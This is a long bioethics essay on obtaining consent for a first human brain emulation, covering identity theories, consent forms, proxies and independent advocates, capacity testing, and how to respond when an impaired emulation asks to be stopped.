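Preservation and scanning concern the volunteer's own body, so the decision is hers, whether she hopes to wake up as the emulation or expects simply to die.

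The consent form should ask separately about analysing the scan, running it, and sharing it with other laboratories. The revised Common Rule lets people give broad consent to the storage and later study of their identifiable data without knowing what each study will be. A sponsor could read such consent as permission to run the scan, since running it is one way of studying it. Counting Ms A's synapses can't hurt the emulation, but running the model might create someone who suffers. Sharing needs its own question because anyone with the file and suitable software could start a copy.

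Feygin and colleagues compare volunteers for emulation with people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project and could not later withdraw their sequences from the public database. They ask whether a donor could retract a brain scan once the emulation was running as a separate individual. They assume the donor is still alive to request this, but Ms A won't be. Destroying her scan and every saved state once the emulation is running could also mean destroying the emulation.

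Whether Ms A can consent to what the team does to the emulation depends on who the emulation is.

### Whether the emulation would be Ms A

Psychological theories of identity hold that a person survives as long as later mental states continue earlier ones in the right way, for example by preserving memories. On these theories a good emulation would be Ms A, so when she agrees to ten confusing minutes in a simulated room, she agrees to something that will happen to her, much as a surgical patient agrees to the pain after an operation.

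Biological theories hold that a person survives only if their brain or body does. Scanning destroys Ms A's brain, so on these theories the emulation would be a new person with her memories. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives an argument for this conclusion that doesn't depend on biology. Suppose a scanner reads Dave's brain without harming it, so that BioDave gets up from the table while DigiDave wakes in a computer. We would naturally think that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, which would be DigiDave once BioDave is gone. But Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view, but he is unsure enough that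 he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

Copying creates a further difficulty for psychological theories. If one emulation is Ms A, then so is a second from the same scan, but one person can't be identical to two. The usual fix is to add that she survives only if she has a single successor. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that two simultaneous emulations would then each be a new person with false memories of her life. Bizarrely, Ms A would have consented for herself if the team started one emulation, but for two strangers if a technician started another at the same moment.

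Branching theories avoid this by letting one person continue as several equal successors. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preservation, reports that some proponents of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating one would be a death. Others think identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible if the memories persist.

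If each successor is a distinct person who continues Ms A, she can consent in advance for all of them, because each is her future. Once two copies start living separately, neither can consent for the other. Ms A also shouldn't be able to volunteer one copy for a harsh test so that the other can live well. Before the split, this looks like accepting a risk for herself, but afterwards one emulation has all the suffering and the other has all the benefit.

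In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object rather than a particular thing. A person could then have many instances, as a book has many copies. Even so, each instance may not be expendable, because an emulation, unlike a copy of a book, might feel something when it is destroyed.

A sponsor can't settle the matter by promising Ms A either survival or a mere replica. Olson imagines two societies with the same scan of Wittgenstein. The British one wants to question a replica, because the interrogation may be traumatic and its members feel he has suffered enough. The Austrian one wants the man himself, to attract visitors, but both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan.

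Changing the technique may not help either. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) compare gradually replacing neurons with artificial ones, replacing them all at once, and scanning a dead brain. They argue that there is no good reason to say a person survives one of these procedures but not another, although many people would trust gradual replacement more than scanning.

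Their argument assumes that each procedure works perfectly, but a first attempt probably won't. They allow that identity can be partial while survival is not. After surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, the family still says that the patient survived. An emulation that had lost Ms A's memories of her last ten years and her sense of humour might be only partly her. She would then have the least authority to decide for it when it was most impaired, which is also when the team would most want to rely on her signed consent.

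### Agreeing as a parent would

If the emulation is someone new, Ms A's position is more like that of a parent enrolling a child. Under American research rules, a parent gives "permission", since "consent" is reserved for people deciding for themselves, and there are limits on what a parent can permit. A study that involves more than minimal risk should normally offer the child a prospect of direct benefit, with a balance of benefit and risk at least as good as that of the available alternatives. Without that prospect, a review board can normally approve only a minor increase over minimal risk, and only to learn something important about a condition the child has.

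A first emulation fits these rules badly. The sponsor could count a good life in a computer as a direct benefit, but would then have to say what the alternatives are for someone who doesn't yet exist.

Ms A knows the emulation's fears and tastes better than a parent knows a child's, because they should be close to her own. But a parent can withdraw permission when the child starts to cry, and Ms A can't do this for the emulation because she will be dead. She also hopes to survive as the emulation, so she might accept risks for it that she would refuse for anyone else.

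### "It will remember agreeing"

A sponsor might say that this dispute does not matter in practice, because the emulation will remember signing the form and will want the study to succeed. A respondent in the biostasis survey came close to this position, observing that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving by emulation would, by definition, keep expressing that enthusiasm.

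Remembering an agreement is different from having made one. If doctors could implant a vivid memory of agreeing to an operation, nobody would accept that memory as the patient's consent. If the emulation is a new person, its memory of signing is false in the same way.

If the emulation is Ms A, the memory is true but doesn't settle what she wants now. People often leave drug trials they remember joining. She was enthusiastic about an outcome in which she could talk to her husband. An emulation with the same values, faced with slurred speech and an empty simulated room, might decide that this wasn't what she had wanted.

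The emulation may also not remember giving consent. Damage around the time of death might leave it with Ms A's memories of childhood but not of her last few days, when she signed the form. The team should film her explaining her decision and show the emulation the recording. The aim is to inform the emulation about how it came to exist, without suggesting that it owes anyone anything.

The sponsor is right that memory would help, because an emulation that remembers the project has some idea of where it is and why. The team can therefore ask for its consent much sooner than they could ask for a child's.

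Feygin and colleagues raise the legal version of this issue when they ask whether an emulation must fulfil a contract that only the original person signed. It probably doesn't have to, whether it is a new person or Ms A herself. A new person was never a party to the contract. If the emulation is Ms A, the law still treats her as dead, and a duty to perform personal services normally ends when the person who owes it dies. Consent to research binds even less than a contract, because under the Common Rule a subject may stop at any time without penalty, and a consent form may not include a waiver of the subject's legal rights. A contract would be more useful for holding the sponsor to Ms A's conditions, if someone living could enforce it.

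### Agreeing to an experience nobody has had

Even when deciding only for herself, Ms A can't know what being an emulation would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about. For example, someone is offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but they are now judging as vampires. People normally decide by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it. With a transformative choice, they can't imagine the outcome, and they would judge it afterwards by different preferences.

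More technical information wouldn't remove the difficulty. Chalmers recalls Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows every physical fact about colour vision but not what it is like to see red. Ms A could likewise read everything written about emulation and still not know what it is like to be an emulation. Critics of Paul reply that people can learn from others who have made the same choice, as future parents do, but the first volunteer will have no one to learn from.

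None of this invalidates Ms A's consent. People can consent to amputations without knowing what life will be like afterwards, because the law requires only that they understand the facts and risks. Paul herself suggests that someone can rationally choose a transformative experience in order to discover what it is like. That would be a good reason for Ms A to volunteer if the emulation will be her, but a poor reason to create someone else, and a board wouldn't accept it from a parent. Her willingness to find out also gives the team little evidence that the emulation will find its life bearable.

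### What goes on Ms A's form

A review board can approve a consent form without deciding whether the emulation will be Ms A or someone new. It can require the full disclosure owed to someone taking risks for herself, and also limit what Ms A can agree to, as it would for someone deciding on another person's behalf. If the emulation is someone new, relying on Ms A's signature alone would mean experimenting on a person who had agreed to nothing. The main drawback of this caution, if the emulation turns out to be Ms A, is that the team has to ask for her consent again.

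Feygin and colleagues concede that no form can list every risk, because nobody knows how others will use the research. They suggest that candidates live with the team for as long as the budget allows, partly to give them time to withdraw. Ms A may not want to spend her last months that way, but several conversations spread over some weeks could serve the same purpose. Her form could cover the foreseeable risks like this:

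| Subject | What the team tells Ms A | What she can instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | The likeliest results are no emulation or an impaired one. It may be frightened and unable to show it. | Which impairments she would find hardest to bear, and why |
| Copying | Anyone who holds the scan could start another emulation. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them would be her. | No copies, and no sharing of the scan or saved states |
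| Pausing | A pause could last for years, and her husband might die before it ends. | How often someone must review a pause, and what to tell the emulation afterwards |
| Privacy | The emulation may reveal secrets, including other people's. | Subjects the team must not raise, and who may see the recordings |
| Legal status | No law guarantees that the emulation will count as a person, own her property or still be married. | Who should hold any money she leaves for its care |

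The volunteer has more authority to forbid uses of her scan than to permit them. If she forbids copying, the team should obey whether the emulation is her or someone new, because she is entitled to refuse that use of her scan. If she permits a painful test, her permission has full force only if she is the one who will feel the pain. An order to delete the emulation if it can't speak could end the life of someone who wants to go on living, so it has less authority than a ban on copying. The team can use her instructions as a guide until it can ask the emulation. It is harder to say how much those instructions should count if the emulation then asks for something different.

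Feygin and colleagues would also extend informed consent to close relations, because emulating a person exposes everyone that person remembers. A veto for every relative seems excessive, since people publish memoirs without asking everyone in them. Ms A's husband should still hear about the project before she signs and be able to put private matters off limits. The team also needs his consent before it records him talking to the emulation. Ms A should know before she decides that he may not want to meet it.

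The form should also cover the possibility that a model unexpectedly becomes conscious. Martine Rothblatt's 2012 paper on the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, which builds personality software from a person's digitised interactions, recommended closer attention to informed consent in case the software became conscious. That software would be a simulation rather than an emulation, but part of Ms A's model could also become conscious during testing. The form should therefore require the team to stop and seek review if a partial model shows signs of awareness.

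### Asking the emulation after it wakes

Researchers already have procedures for people who were enrolled in a study before they could consent. When a child in a long American study becomes an adult, the team normally has to seek that adult's own consent. In emergency research, doctors may sometimes enrol unconscious patients, but they must tell the patients as soon as feasible that they are in a study and can leave it. Ms A's emulation can't consent to its first minute either, so the team should ask for its consent as early as possible.

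Under the staged schedule, the earliest realistic opportunity to ask the emulation is the ten-minute run at normal speed. Someone from outside the team, whom Ms A had met, could tell the emulation where it is, play part of her recorded message and ask whether it wants to continue for now. A "yes" would cover only the rest of that session. Silence wouldn't count as a "yes", because an emulation with a faulty voice link may be unable to object. American rules on research with children already don't count a mere failure to object as assent.

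The emulation cannot give fuller consent until it can speak and form new memories. The same person would explain the choices, ask the emulation to repeat them in its own words, and return to them later. The emulation should answer separately about further tests, copying, access to records of its brain activity, and repairs that might alter its memory or mood.

The emulation cannot think while it is paused between stages, so if it wants a day to decide, the team has to run it for a day, and that day counts towards its exposure.

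The team could abuse saved states by restoring an emulation to a state from before it refused and asking again more persuasively. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of producing a "yes", twenty attempts would produce at least one about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The first answer should therefore stand, and the team should log each time it asks.

An impaired emulation may understand some choices but not others. Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, proposes consent procedures that vary with a system's abilities. They are meant for AI systems that might be conscious, but parts of them would suit emulations. Wolfson rates autonomy from 1 to 5. At level 3, a system gives simplified consent with an advocate's help. At level 2, advocates make most decisions in the system's interests, considering any preferences it can express. Research stops automatically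 for reassessment if a pattern of refusals suggests the system is becoming able to consent. This pause would help with an emulation whose abilities might change after a repair.

Wolfson also wants evidence that a refusal isn't just programmed output. That worry is less serious for an emulation, since nobody programmed its refusals, but they could still come from confusion. A larger problem is that Wolfson offers less protection as a subject's autonomy rises, and the least to a fully competent adult. An emulation with all of Ms A's intelligence would still depend on people who could pause, copy or rewind it, so it would need strong protection even at level 5.

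Ms A's emulation is so forgetful on day 3 that it would probably rate no higher than level 2, so somebody else would have to make most of its decisions.

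## Appointing proxies and independent advocates

Ms A's emulation forgets a question within minutes, so on day 3 someone else has to decide whether it has another session. Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. A proxy, who has legal authority to decide for someone without capacity, could make the decision. An independent advocate, who has no stake in the study, could watch over the emulation's interests while others decide.

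The proxy and the independent advocate both need to be in place before the first run. A team that waits until something goes wrong will already know what the advocate will find when it chooses one. Ms A will also be dead by then, so the advocate will never have met her or heard how she talks when she is frightened. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* also calls for oversight of emulation to be in place before anyone needs it. Volunteers have their own reason to insist on early appointments. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the fear of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with other interests, and this fear may be worse for people who expect the emulation to be them.

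### What existing roles allow

In American research, a "legally authorized representative" consents for an adult without capacity. The Code of Federal Regulations defines the representative as a person, court or other body with legal authority to consent for a "prospective subject", so the representative decides before participation begins. According to HHS, state or local law determines who qualifies. The accreditation body AAHRPP notes that guardians and proxy decision makers qualify in some states but not in others.

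Ms A's husband could probably have represented her while she was alive. His authority wouldn't automatically extend to the emulation, because a power of attorney ends when the person who granted it dies, and no state has said who an emulation's next of kin is. Where no law settles the matter, federal rules define the representative as someone the institution's own policy accepts to give consent outside research. A company hosting the study could then pick the representative itself, which a board should not allow.

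If a study involving children in state care carries more than minimal risk and offers them no direct benefit, the board must require an advocate for each child in addition to the guardian. According to eCFR's *Wards*, the advocate must have suitable experience, act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part, and have no other tie to the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation. This is close to what an emulation needs, but the regulation gives the advocate no right to read records, halt a session or appeal. Eastern Michigan University's *Wards of the State* adds that advocates must attend all consent discussions and have time to confer with the child. The federal rule also lets one advocate serve several children. This would be a mistake with copies of an emulation, because sparing one copy an unpleasant test might mean giving it to another.

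For research on prisoners, eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* requires the review board to include at least one prisoner or suitably experienced prisoner representative. This member can vote against a study but represents prisoners in general, so an individual prisoner still has nobody to call if a session goes badly.

Under England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the researcher must look for a consultee who cares for the person, or takes an interest in their welfare, without being paid for it. If there is nobody, the researcher nominates someone with no connection to the project. The consultee gives advice rather than consent, but if they think the person would want to decline or withdraw, the researcher must leave that person out of the study or remove them from it.

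The Act makes two exceptions that a sponsor might try to use. Researchers may continue treatment if stopping it would seriously endanger the person's health, and a sponsor could describe the run itself as the treatment. Researchers may also act before consulting anyone when urgent treatment leaves no time, usually with the agreement of a doctor outside the project. Neither exception suits an emulation that the team can safely pause.

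The Act also creates an independent mental capacity advocate, who has stronger powers but a different job. Mental Health Law Online's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* shows that the advocate's role covers decisions about serious medical treatment, accommodation and detention, while research is dealt with in separate sections. When the health service plans serious treatment for someone who has no family or friends to consult, it must normally instruct an advocate. The advocate may interview the person in private, copy relevant health records and seek a further medical opinion. The health service has to consider what the advocate says but doesn't have to follow it. Whoever holds the records decides which are relevant, and in an emulation study that would be the research team.

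### Substituted judgment and best interests

A proxy can decide by one of two standards. Substituted judgment means choosing what the person would have chosen if they had capacity. For example, a proxy for a comatose patient with failing kidneys asks whether the patient would have agreed to dialysis. Best interests means choosing what is best for the person now. The two standards overlap in English law, where judging best interests includes considering the person's past and present wishes. Those wishes don't automatically settle the decision.

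Substituted judgment and best interests can lead to different decisions for an emulation. Suppose Ms A told her husband that she would put up with almost anything for science. He might approve a week of memory tests that upset the emulation if he used substituted judgment, but he would probably refuse if he used best interests, because he would then ask what the emulation gets out of the week.

Proxies can sensibly use substituted judgment for matters of taste, such as whom the emulation would like to see and what it would want to know about its condition. Best interests should limit how much discomfort anyone may approve. Proxies may not keep to this division, however. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Five of them rejected a tool for predicting patients' preferences because they had based their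 decisions on best interests.

### How often proxies are right

Substituted judgment depends on predicting what someone would want, and proxies are only moderately good at it. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2006 review (Shalowitz et al.), combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Researchers described situations such as a coma after a stroke, asked the patients which treatments they would want, and separately asked the proxies to predict the answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Proxies whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier discussion of the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy.

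Decisions about joining research may be harder still. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a separate study with the same main title, interviewed 200 emergency patients and the companions they had named as proxies. The patients, none of whom had been diagnosed with a stroke, said what they would choose if they had one. Patients and proxies agreed 96% of the time about a standard clot-dissolving drug, mainly because almost everyone wanted it. Only five patients refused the drug, and four of their proxies accepted it.

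For two hypothetical trials, agreement fell to 74% and 49%. In the second trial, 84 patients refused to take part, but 43 of their proxies said yes. The proxies still rated their certainty that the patient had made the same choice at 7.5 out of 10. Neither patients nor proxies could answer "undecided". That trial was also hard to explain because the odds of getting each treatment shifted as results came in, and a first emulation would be much harder to explain.

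The 68% figure is therefore probably too high for Ms A's emulation. Most of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved life-saving treatment, and people have at least heard of ventilators and resuscitation. Nobody has ever been an emulation, so a proxy can't draw on what other emulations wanted.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a possible alternative to proxies. Their rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. This crude rule, based on surveys of Americans in general, was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for proxies in the same scenarios. There are no emulations to survey, but a sponsor that enrolled people years before their deaths could ask them all about the same scenarios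 and at least learn what volunteers say before emulation.

Preparation might still help a little. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of its studies, proxies did better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Ms A's husband could easily sit in on a similar conversation.

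A proxy who is right 68% of the time makes about three mistakes in ten decisions. Mistakenly pausing an emulation does much less harm than mistakenly deleting it or putting it through an hour of terror, so proxies should have much more freedom to pause an emulation than to delete it or approve a risky test.

### Who could speak for Ms A's emulation

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Likely error |
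|---|---|---|---|
| Next of kin | Years of living with Ms A | Wants her back, or stands to inherit | Continues out of hope, or stops because the emulation upsets them |
| Person named by Ms A | What she explained while preparing | Usually smaller, unless they have ties to the project | Follows her old instructions after the emulation's wishes have changed |
| Professional advocate | Research rules and signs of distress, but little about Ms A | May want more work from sponsors | Defers to the scientists, or assumes everyone wants the same things |
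| Biological original | Her own values and memories up to the scan | Shares a spouse, savings and secrets with the emulation | Assumes it feels as she would |
| Healthier copy | The same memories, plus experience of being an emulation | Depends on the sponsor to keep running | Underestimates damage it doesn't have, or misses a fault it shares |

Her husband's love for her is a good reason to involve him, but it doesn't guarantee that he will judge her wishes accurately. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people deciding for their partners couldn't entirely put their own wishes aside. Some errors seemed to come from different attitudes to risk, so a cautious husband might refuse things that an adventurous wife would accept. When a study has little to offer the emulation, that mistake is safer than wrongly consenting.

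The biological original could speak for the emulation only if someone invents a scan that captures enough detail without destroying the brain. She would know more about its past than anyone else, but it might be confined to a simulated room while she went home to her husband. She might also want it switched off because it could reveal her secrets.

A healthier copy is the only candidate that would know what being an emulation is like. But the sponsor could start several copies, ask each about the planned tests and appoint the most agreeable. The copy would also be another participant who would need an advocate, and Ms A may have forbidden copying. If a copy already existed for some other reason, it would be more useful as a witness. An AI imitation built from Ms A's messages would be a weaker witness. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* lists medical decision-making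 among the proposed uses of such systems and warns of misrepresentation and manipulation.

It is probably best for Ms A to name a proxy who knows her and for the review board to appoint a professional advocate who knows what to ask the team. No law clearly gives either of them authority over an emulation, so the board should make their powers a condition of approval, and the sponsor should accept those powers in a contract that the proxy and the advocate can each enforce in their own name.

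A session would go ahead only if both the proxy and the advocate agreed. Suppose each would wrongly approve a third of the sessions the emulation would have refused, and wrongly refuse a third of those it would have wanted. If their errors were independent, they would let through only a ninth of the unwanted sessions (1/3 × 1/3) but block five-ninths of the wanted ones (1 − 2/3 × 2/3). That is a lot of research to lose, though a refused session can usually take place later.

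The team can also test how well the proxy predicts the emulation's choices. Before a session, the proxy predicts small choices, such as whether the emulation will want music or a photograph of her husband, and then the emulation chooses for itself. A proxy who gets these choices wrong shouldn't be approving dangerous tests, though getting them right doesn't prove that the proxy is right about those tests.

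### What the advocate must be able to do

Farahany and Greely compared the guardian they proposed for brain tissue to a guardian ad litem, whom American courts appoint to represent a child's interests in a custody dispute. An emulation's advocate would need more practical powers, because the researchers running the emulation control everything it sees and hears.

The advocate should have complete, read-only access to the logs and saved states, including a record of every start, pause, restoration and copy. The system should send each log entry to a computer outside the sponsor's control as it is written, so that nobody can alter it later. The advocate's experts should normally study saved states without running them, because running one would subject an emulation to further experience.

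It is difficult for an emulation to talk privately with its advocate when the team records every simulated neuron. The system would have to encrypt the recording and give the advocate the only key, while an automatic monitor checked for signs of a seizure. The next saved state would still contain the emulation's memory of the conversation, so the team must agree not to decode that memory, question the emulation about it, or restore an earlier state to erase it.

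Like the monitoring committee, the advocate needs her own control that can pause the run without an engineer's approval, and she should test it before each stage. Someone with this power has to be present whenever the emulation is running, so the 24-hour session in the staged schedule would need several people working shifts. A pause should last until the review board has heard from both sides. The advocate shouldn't be able to order deletion.

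The sponsor should pay for all this in advance, into a trust that it can't empty. If the advocate, the relief staff and a technical expert cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), ten years would cost $5 million, a small fraction of the likely cost of the emulation. The advocate's pay should be the same whether the emulation is running or paused, so that the advocate has no financial reason to prefer either.

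If the sponsor challenges a pause, the advocate should be able to take the dispute to the board and then to a court, and the emulation should stay paused until there is a ruling. Because the advocate can also be wrong, the proxy, or the emulation itself if it is able, should be able to complain to the board and ask for a new advocate.

### An advocate who can't read the data

An advocate with all these powers could still fail to protect the emulation. Suppose the emulation says "stop this" on day 3 and the advocate asks what is happening. An engineer shows her a distress score of 0.2, well below the alarm level of 0.6, and says the words are probably a loop in the speech model. The advocate has every log but can't interpret any of them, so she lets the session continue. A month later, someone discovers that the team had calibrated the score on mice and that it doesn't respond to human panic.

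The advocate did her job, but the team effectively made the decision. Adding a proxy wouldn't have helped if he had heard the same explanation from the same engineer, because any mistake in it could have misled them both. A private conversation with the emulation might not have helped either, since the team also built its voice.

The advocate therefore needs her own analyst, paid from the same trust and using software the team didn't write. The analyst should practise on animal emulations with known faults before Ms A's emulation first runs. The advocate should also have a simple way to get yes-or-no answers from the emulation that bypasses its simulated voice, and should test it herself.

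An independent analyst may be hard to find, because the field is so small that many qualified people will know the team or hope to work for it. The board could instead recruit from a rival laboratory, or choose a neurologist who treats patients unable to speak, though neither would know the team's model as well as its builders. When the advocate and her analyst can't tell whether the team's explanation is right, she should pause the run.

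## When an impaired emulation asks to be stopped

When Ms A's emulation says "stop this" on day 3, nobody knows what it wants to stop, whether it understands what it is asking for, or whether a fault in the model produced the words. The team should pause the run before investigating. The next step depends partly on whether the emulation has decisional capacity, but the usual tests require a person to speak clearly and remember the question.

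### Testing capacity in an emulation that slurs and forgets

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out four abilities that make up capacity, and most assessments still use them. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease* describes how interviewers test each ability. People show understanding by putting what they have heard into their own words, and appreciation by recognising that it applies to them. They show reasoning by comparing the options and working out consequences that nobody has mentioned. Finally, they have to state a choice and explain how they reached it.

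Appelbaum and Grisso's work also led to an interview for research studies, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR). The interviewer describes a particular study and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. In the version used for *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people*, thirteen of the questions tested understanding. The manual for the related interview on treatment decisions sets no pass mark, according to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*. Interviews like these still depend on the clinician's judgment, as *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* points out.

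A clear request is weak evidence of capacity. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with Alzheimer's scored an average of 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice, but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the benefits and risks. Ms A's emulation could say "stop this" plainly without knowing that it is an emulation.

Capacity also depends on the decision. A patient may be able to decide about a blood test but not about joining a complicated drug trial. Similarly, the emulation may be able to decide whether to finish a memory test but not whether to be deleted.

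Understanding is the hardest ability to test in someone who forgets within minutes. In *because I am something special*, interviews with children took 35 to 60 minutes, and Ms A's emulation would forget the start of such an interview long before the end. The interviewer could instead give it one fact at a time, ask about that fact straight away, and leave a written summary on the wall of the simulated room. This approach is compatible with English law, because under the Mental Capacity Act, remembering the relevant information only briefly doesn't by itself mean that someone lacks capacity.

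If the emulation's speech is slurred, the team could borrow from *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, which adapted the interview for people with intellectual disability. The adapted version used multiple-choice questions and let participants try again after seeing the information a second time. The emulation could answer by looking left or right, provided the advocate had first checked that it could control its eyes.

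To show appreciation, the emulation would have to accept that it is running on a computer and that its memory is faulty. The interviewer shouldn't mark it down for insisting that it is or isn't Ms A, because philosophers disagree about that. To show reasoning, it could briefly compare two options, such as resting now and finishing the test first.

The interviewer can check the final choice by reversing the question, so that an emulation that wants to stop has to answer "no" instead of "yes". An emulation that says "yes" both times is probably confused or stuck in a loop. But if it makes the same choice both times and has forgotten the first question, its answers are better evidence than most patients can give, because it can't be trying to be consistent.

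### Whether higher stakes demand more capacity

Philosophers disagree about whether people should need more ability to make a riskier decision. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended such a sliding scale in 1989, arguing that a capacity test has to balance people's freedom against the harm they might do themselves. Oddly, this means a patient could have the capacity to accept a life-saving operation but not to refuse it, although the facts are the same. Mark Wicclair and other critics think this gives doctors a reason to question capacity only when patients disagree with them. They think a decision requires more ability if it is harder to understand, regardless of its risk.

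The dispute matters less here than in a hospital. A pause is low in risk and easy to understand, so either side could accept a very low standard for requesting one. Deletion is irreversible and hard to understand, because it involves saved states, possible repairs and the meaning of never waking. Either side would set a high standard for requesting it. Agreeing to an unpleasant test falls between the two. A sponsor has the standards backwards if it accepts a mumbled "yes" to another session but requires a full assessment before it honours "stop".

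### Asking again from a saved state

The team could restart the emulation from a state saved just before the interview and ask again with a different interviewer, different wording or a corrected voice link, which would be impossible with a human patient. If everything else stayed the same, a different answer would probably be due to whatever the team had changed. Repeating the interview unchanged might add nothing, since a model with no randomness gives identical answers to identical questions.

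Each restart also returns the emulation to the condition it asked to leave, and adds to its exposure whether or not it remembers the interview. A board could allow one restart if the proxy and the advocate agree that the recordings don't show what the emulation meant. The restart should be used only to interpret the request, not to get a different answer.

### What "stop this" could mean

| Possible meaning | What would answer it | Ability needed to ask |
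|---|---|---|
| Stop this test | End the test but leave the emulation its company | Almost none |
| Stop this session | Let it rest, or pause it | Almost none |
| Stop this condition | Pause it and try to repair the fault | Little to ask for help, more to choose a repair |
| Stop my existence | A pause with no planned end, or deletion | Little for a pause, full capacity for deletion |

People will tend to interpret the request in the way that suits them. A researcher who needs the data may decide that the emulation is tired of word lists. Ms A's husband may hear a plea for a cure or, if he can't bear to watch, a wish to die. The emulation may not have distinguished between these meanings, just as someone in severe pain who shouts "make it stop" hasn't chosen between morphine and death.

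A pause deals with all four temporarily. It is a poor answer only to the first, because an emulation that disliked the test but was enjoying a conversation would lose the conversation too.

### Why the team should pause first

Chomanski's discussion of emulations helps explain why the request is urgent. It starts from a definition on which people are vulnerable to someone if they need something that only that person can give, and that person is free to withhold it. An emulation that wants to stop fits this definition because it can't leave on its own and may not even be able to faint.

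As with the stopping rules, a needless pause does little harm, but nobody can undo an hour of suffering. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm, mostly in lost research, and another hour of real distress does 50. With those invented numbers, pausing is better whenever the chance that the distress is real exceeds about 2%. A capacity interview can't come before the pause, because it would keep the emulation running for most of that hour.

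Pausing also seems much less serious than killing. Anders Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it always ends experience and identity irreversibly. A pause does neither, provided that somebody eventually restarts the emulation.

The first objection comes from that condition. An emulation can't tell a ten-minute pause from a thousand-year one, and a pause that never ends is the same for it as deletion. Long pauses are also risky. If bankruptcy, neglect or hardware failure has a 2% chance each year of destroying a saved state, that state has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. Even if it survives, everyone the emulation knew may be dead. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* raises the open question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society, which it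 couldn't do at all during a long pause.

A second objection is that a pause lets the sponsor leave the emulation's request for help unanswered for years, or forever. A paused emulation costs little and doesn't complain, and its sponsor can truthfully say that nobody is suffering. The board could prevent this by requiring a written decision from the sponsor within, say, 30 days of any pause that follows a request to stop. The sponsor would have to repair the emulation, restart it under changed conditions, or extend the pause, giving reasons and a new date. If the sponsor missed the deadline, control of the saved states would pass to the trust that pays the advocate.

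BioEdge suggests that emulations might demand a right to run from time to time. Waking emulations regularly would guard against neglect, but it would be cruel to one that woke in terror each time. Before each restart, the team should therefore change something that gives them reason to expect a better result.

### Objections from people without capacity

In research ethics, a person's objection counts even if they lack the capacity to consent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should respect the dissent of a participant who can't give consent. Under the English Mental Capacity Act, researchers may not do anything to which such a person appears to object, by showing signs of resistance or otherwise, unless they are protecting the person from harm or relieving pain. If the person indicates in any way that they want to leave the project, such as by saying "Stop this," the researchers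 must withdraw them without delay.

American rules are weaker because a board can decide that a child's agreement isn't necessary if the study offers an important health benefit available only through research. A sponsor could argue that running is the only life an emulation can have, so the benefit could hardly be greater. That argument might support running the emulation at some point, but it wouldn't justify continuing a word-list test on day 3.

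Dissent rules were written for people who can leave a study and go on living, so they give less guidance here than they seem to. An emulation that leaves a study stops running unless someone else runs it.

### Two burn patients

In 1973 a propane explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. Cowart, who was 25, lost his sight and most of his fingers. During 14 months of very painful treatment, he repeatedly asked his doctors to stop and let him die. Gerrek (2018) recounts in *Getting Past Dax* that a respected psychiatrist found he had the capacity to make his own decisions, but his mother kept consenting to treatment and the doctors continued it. Winslade writes in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that the doctors disregarded his pleas on the grounds that he was incompetent, although he argued his case calmly in a film made in 1974. Cowart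 later became a lawyer and was glad to be alive, but he still maintained that the doctors should have let him die.

Gerrek compares his story with that of Andrea Rubin, who was burned over 58% of her body in a car fire in 2014. Doctors kept her sedated for about two months. Her friends begged them to let her die because she wouldn't want to live that way, but her father consented to treatment. Rubin now agrees she would have refused, and thinks the doctors would have been wrong to listen. She doubts she had capacity until weeks after the sedation ended. In another study Gerrek cites, burn patients interviewed two to nine years later all thought informed consent had been unrealistic at the time of the injury.

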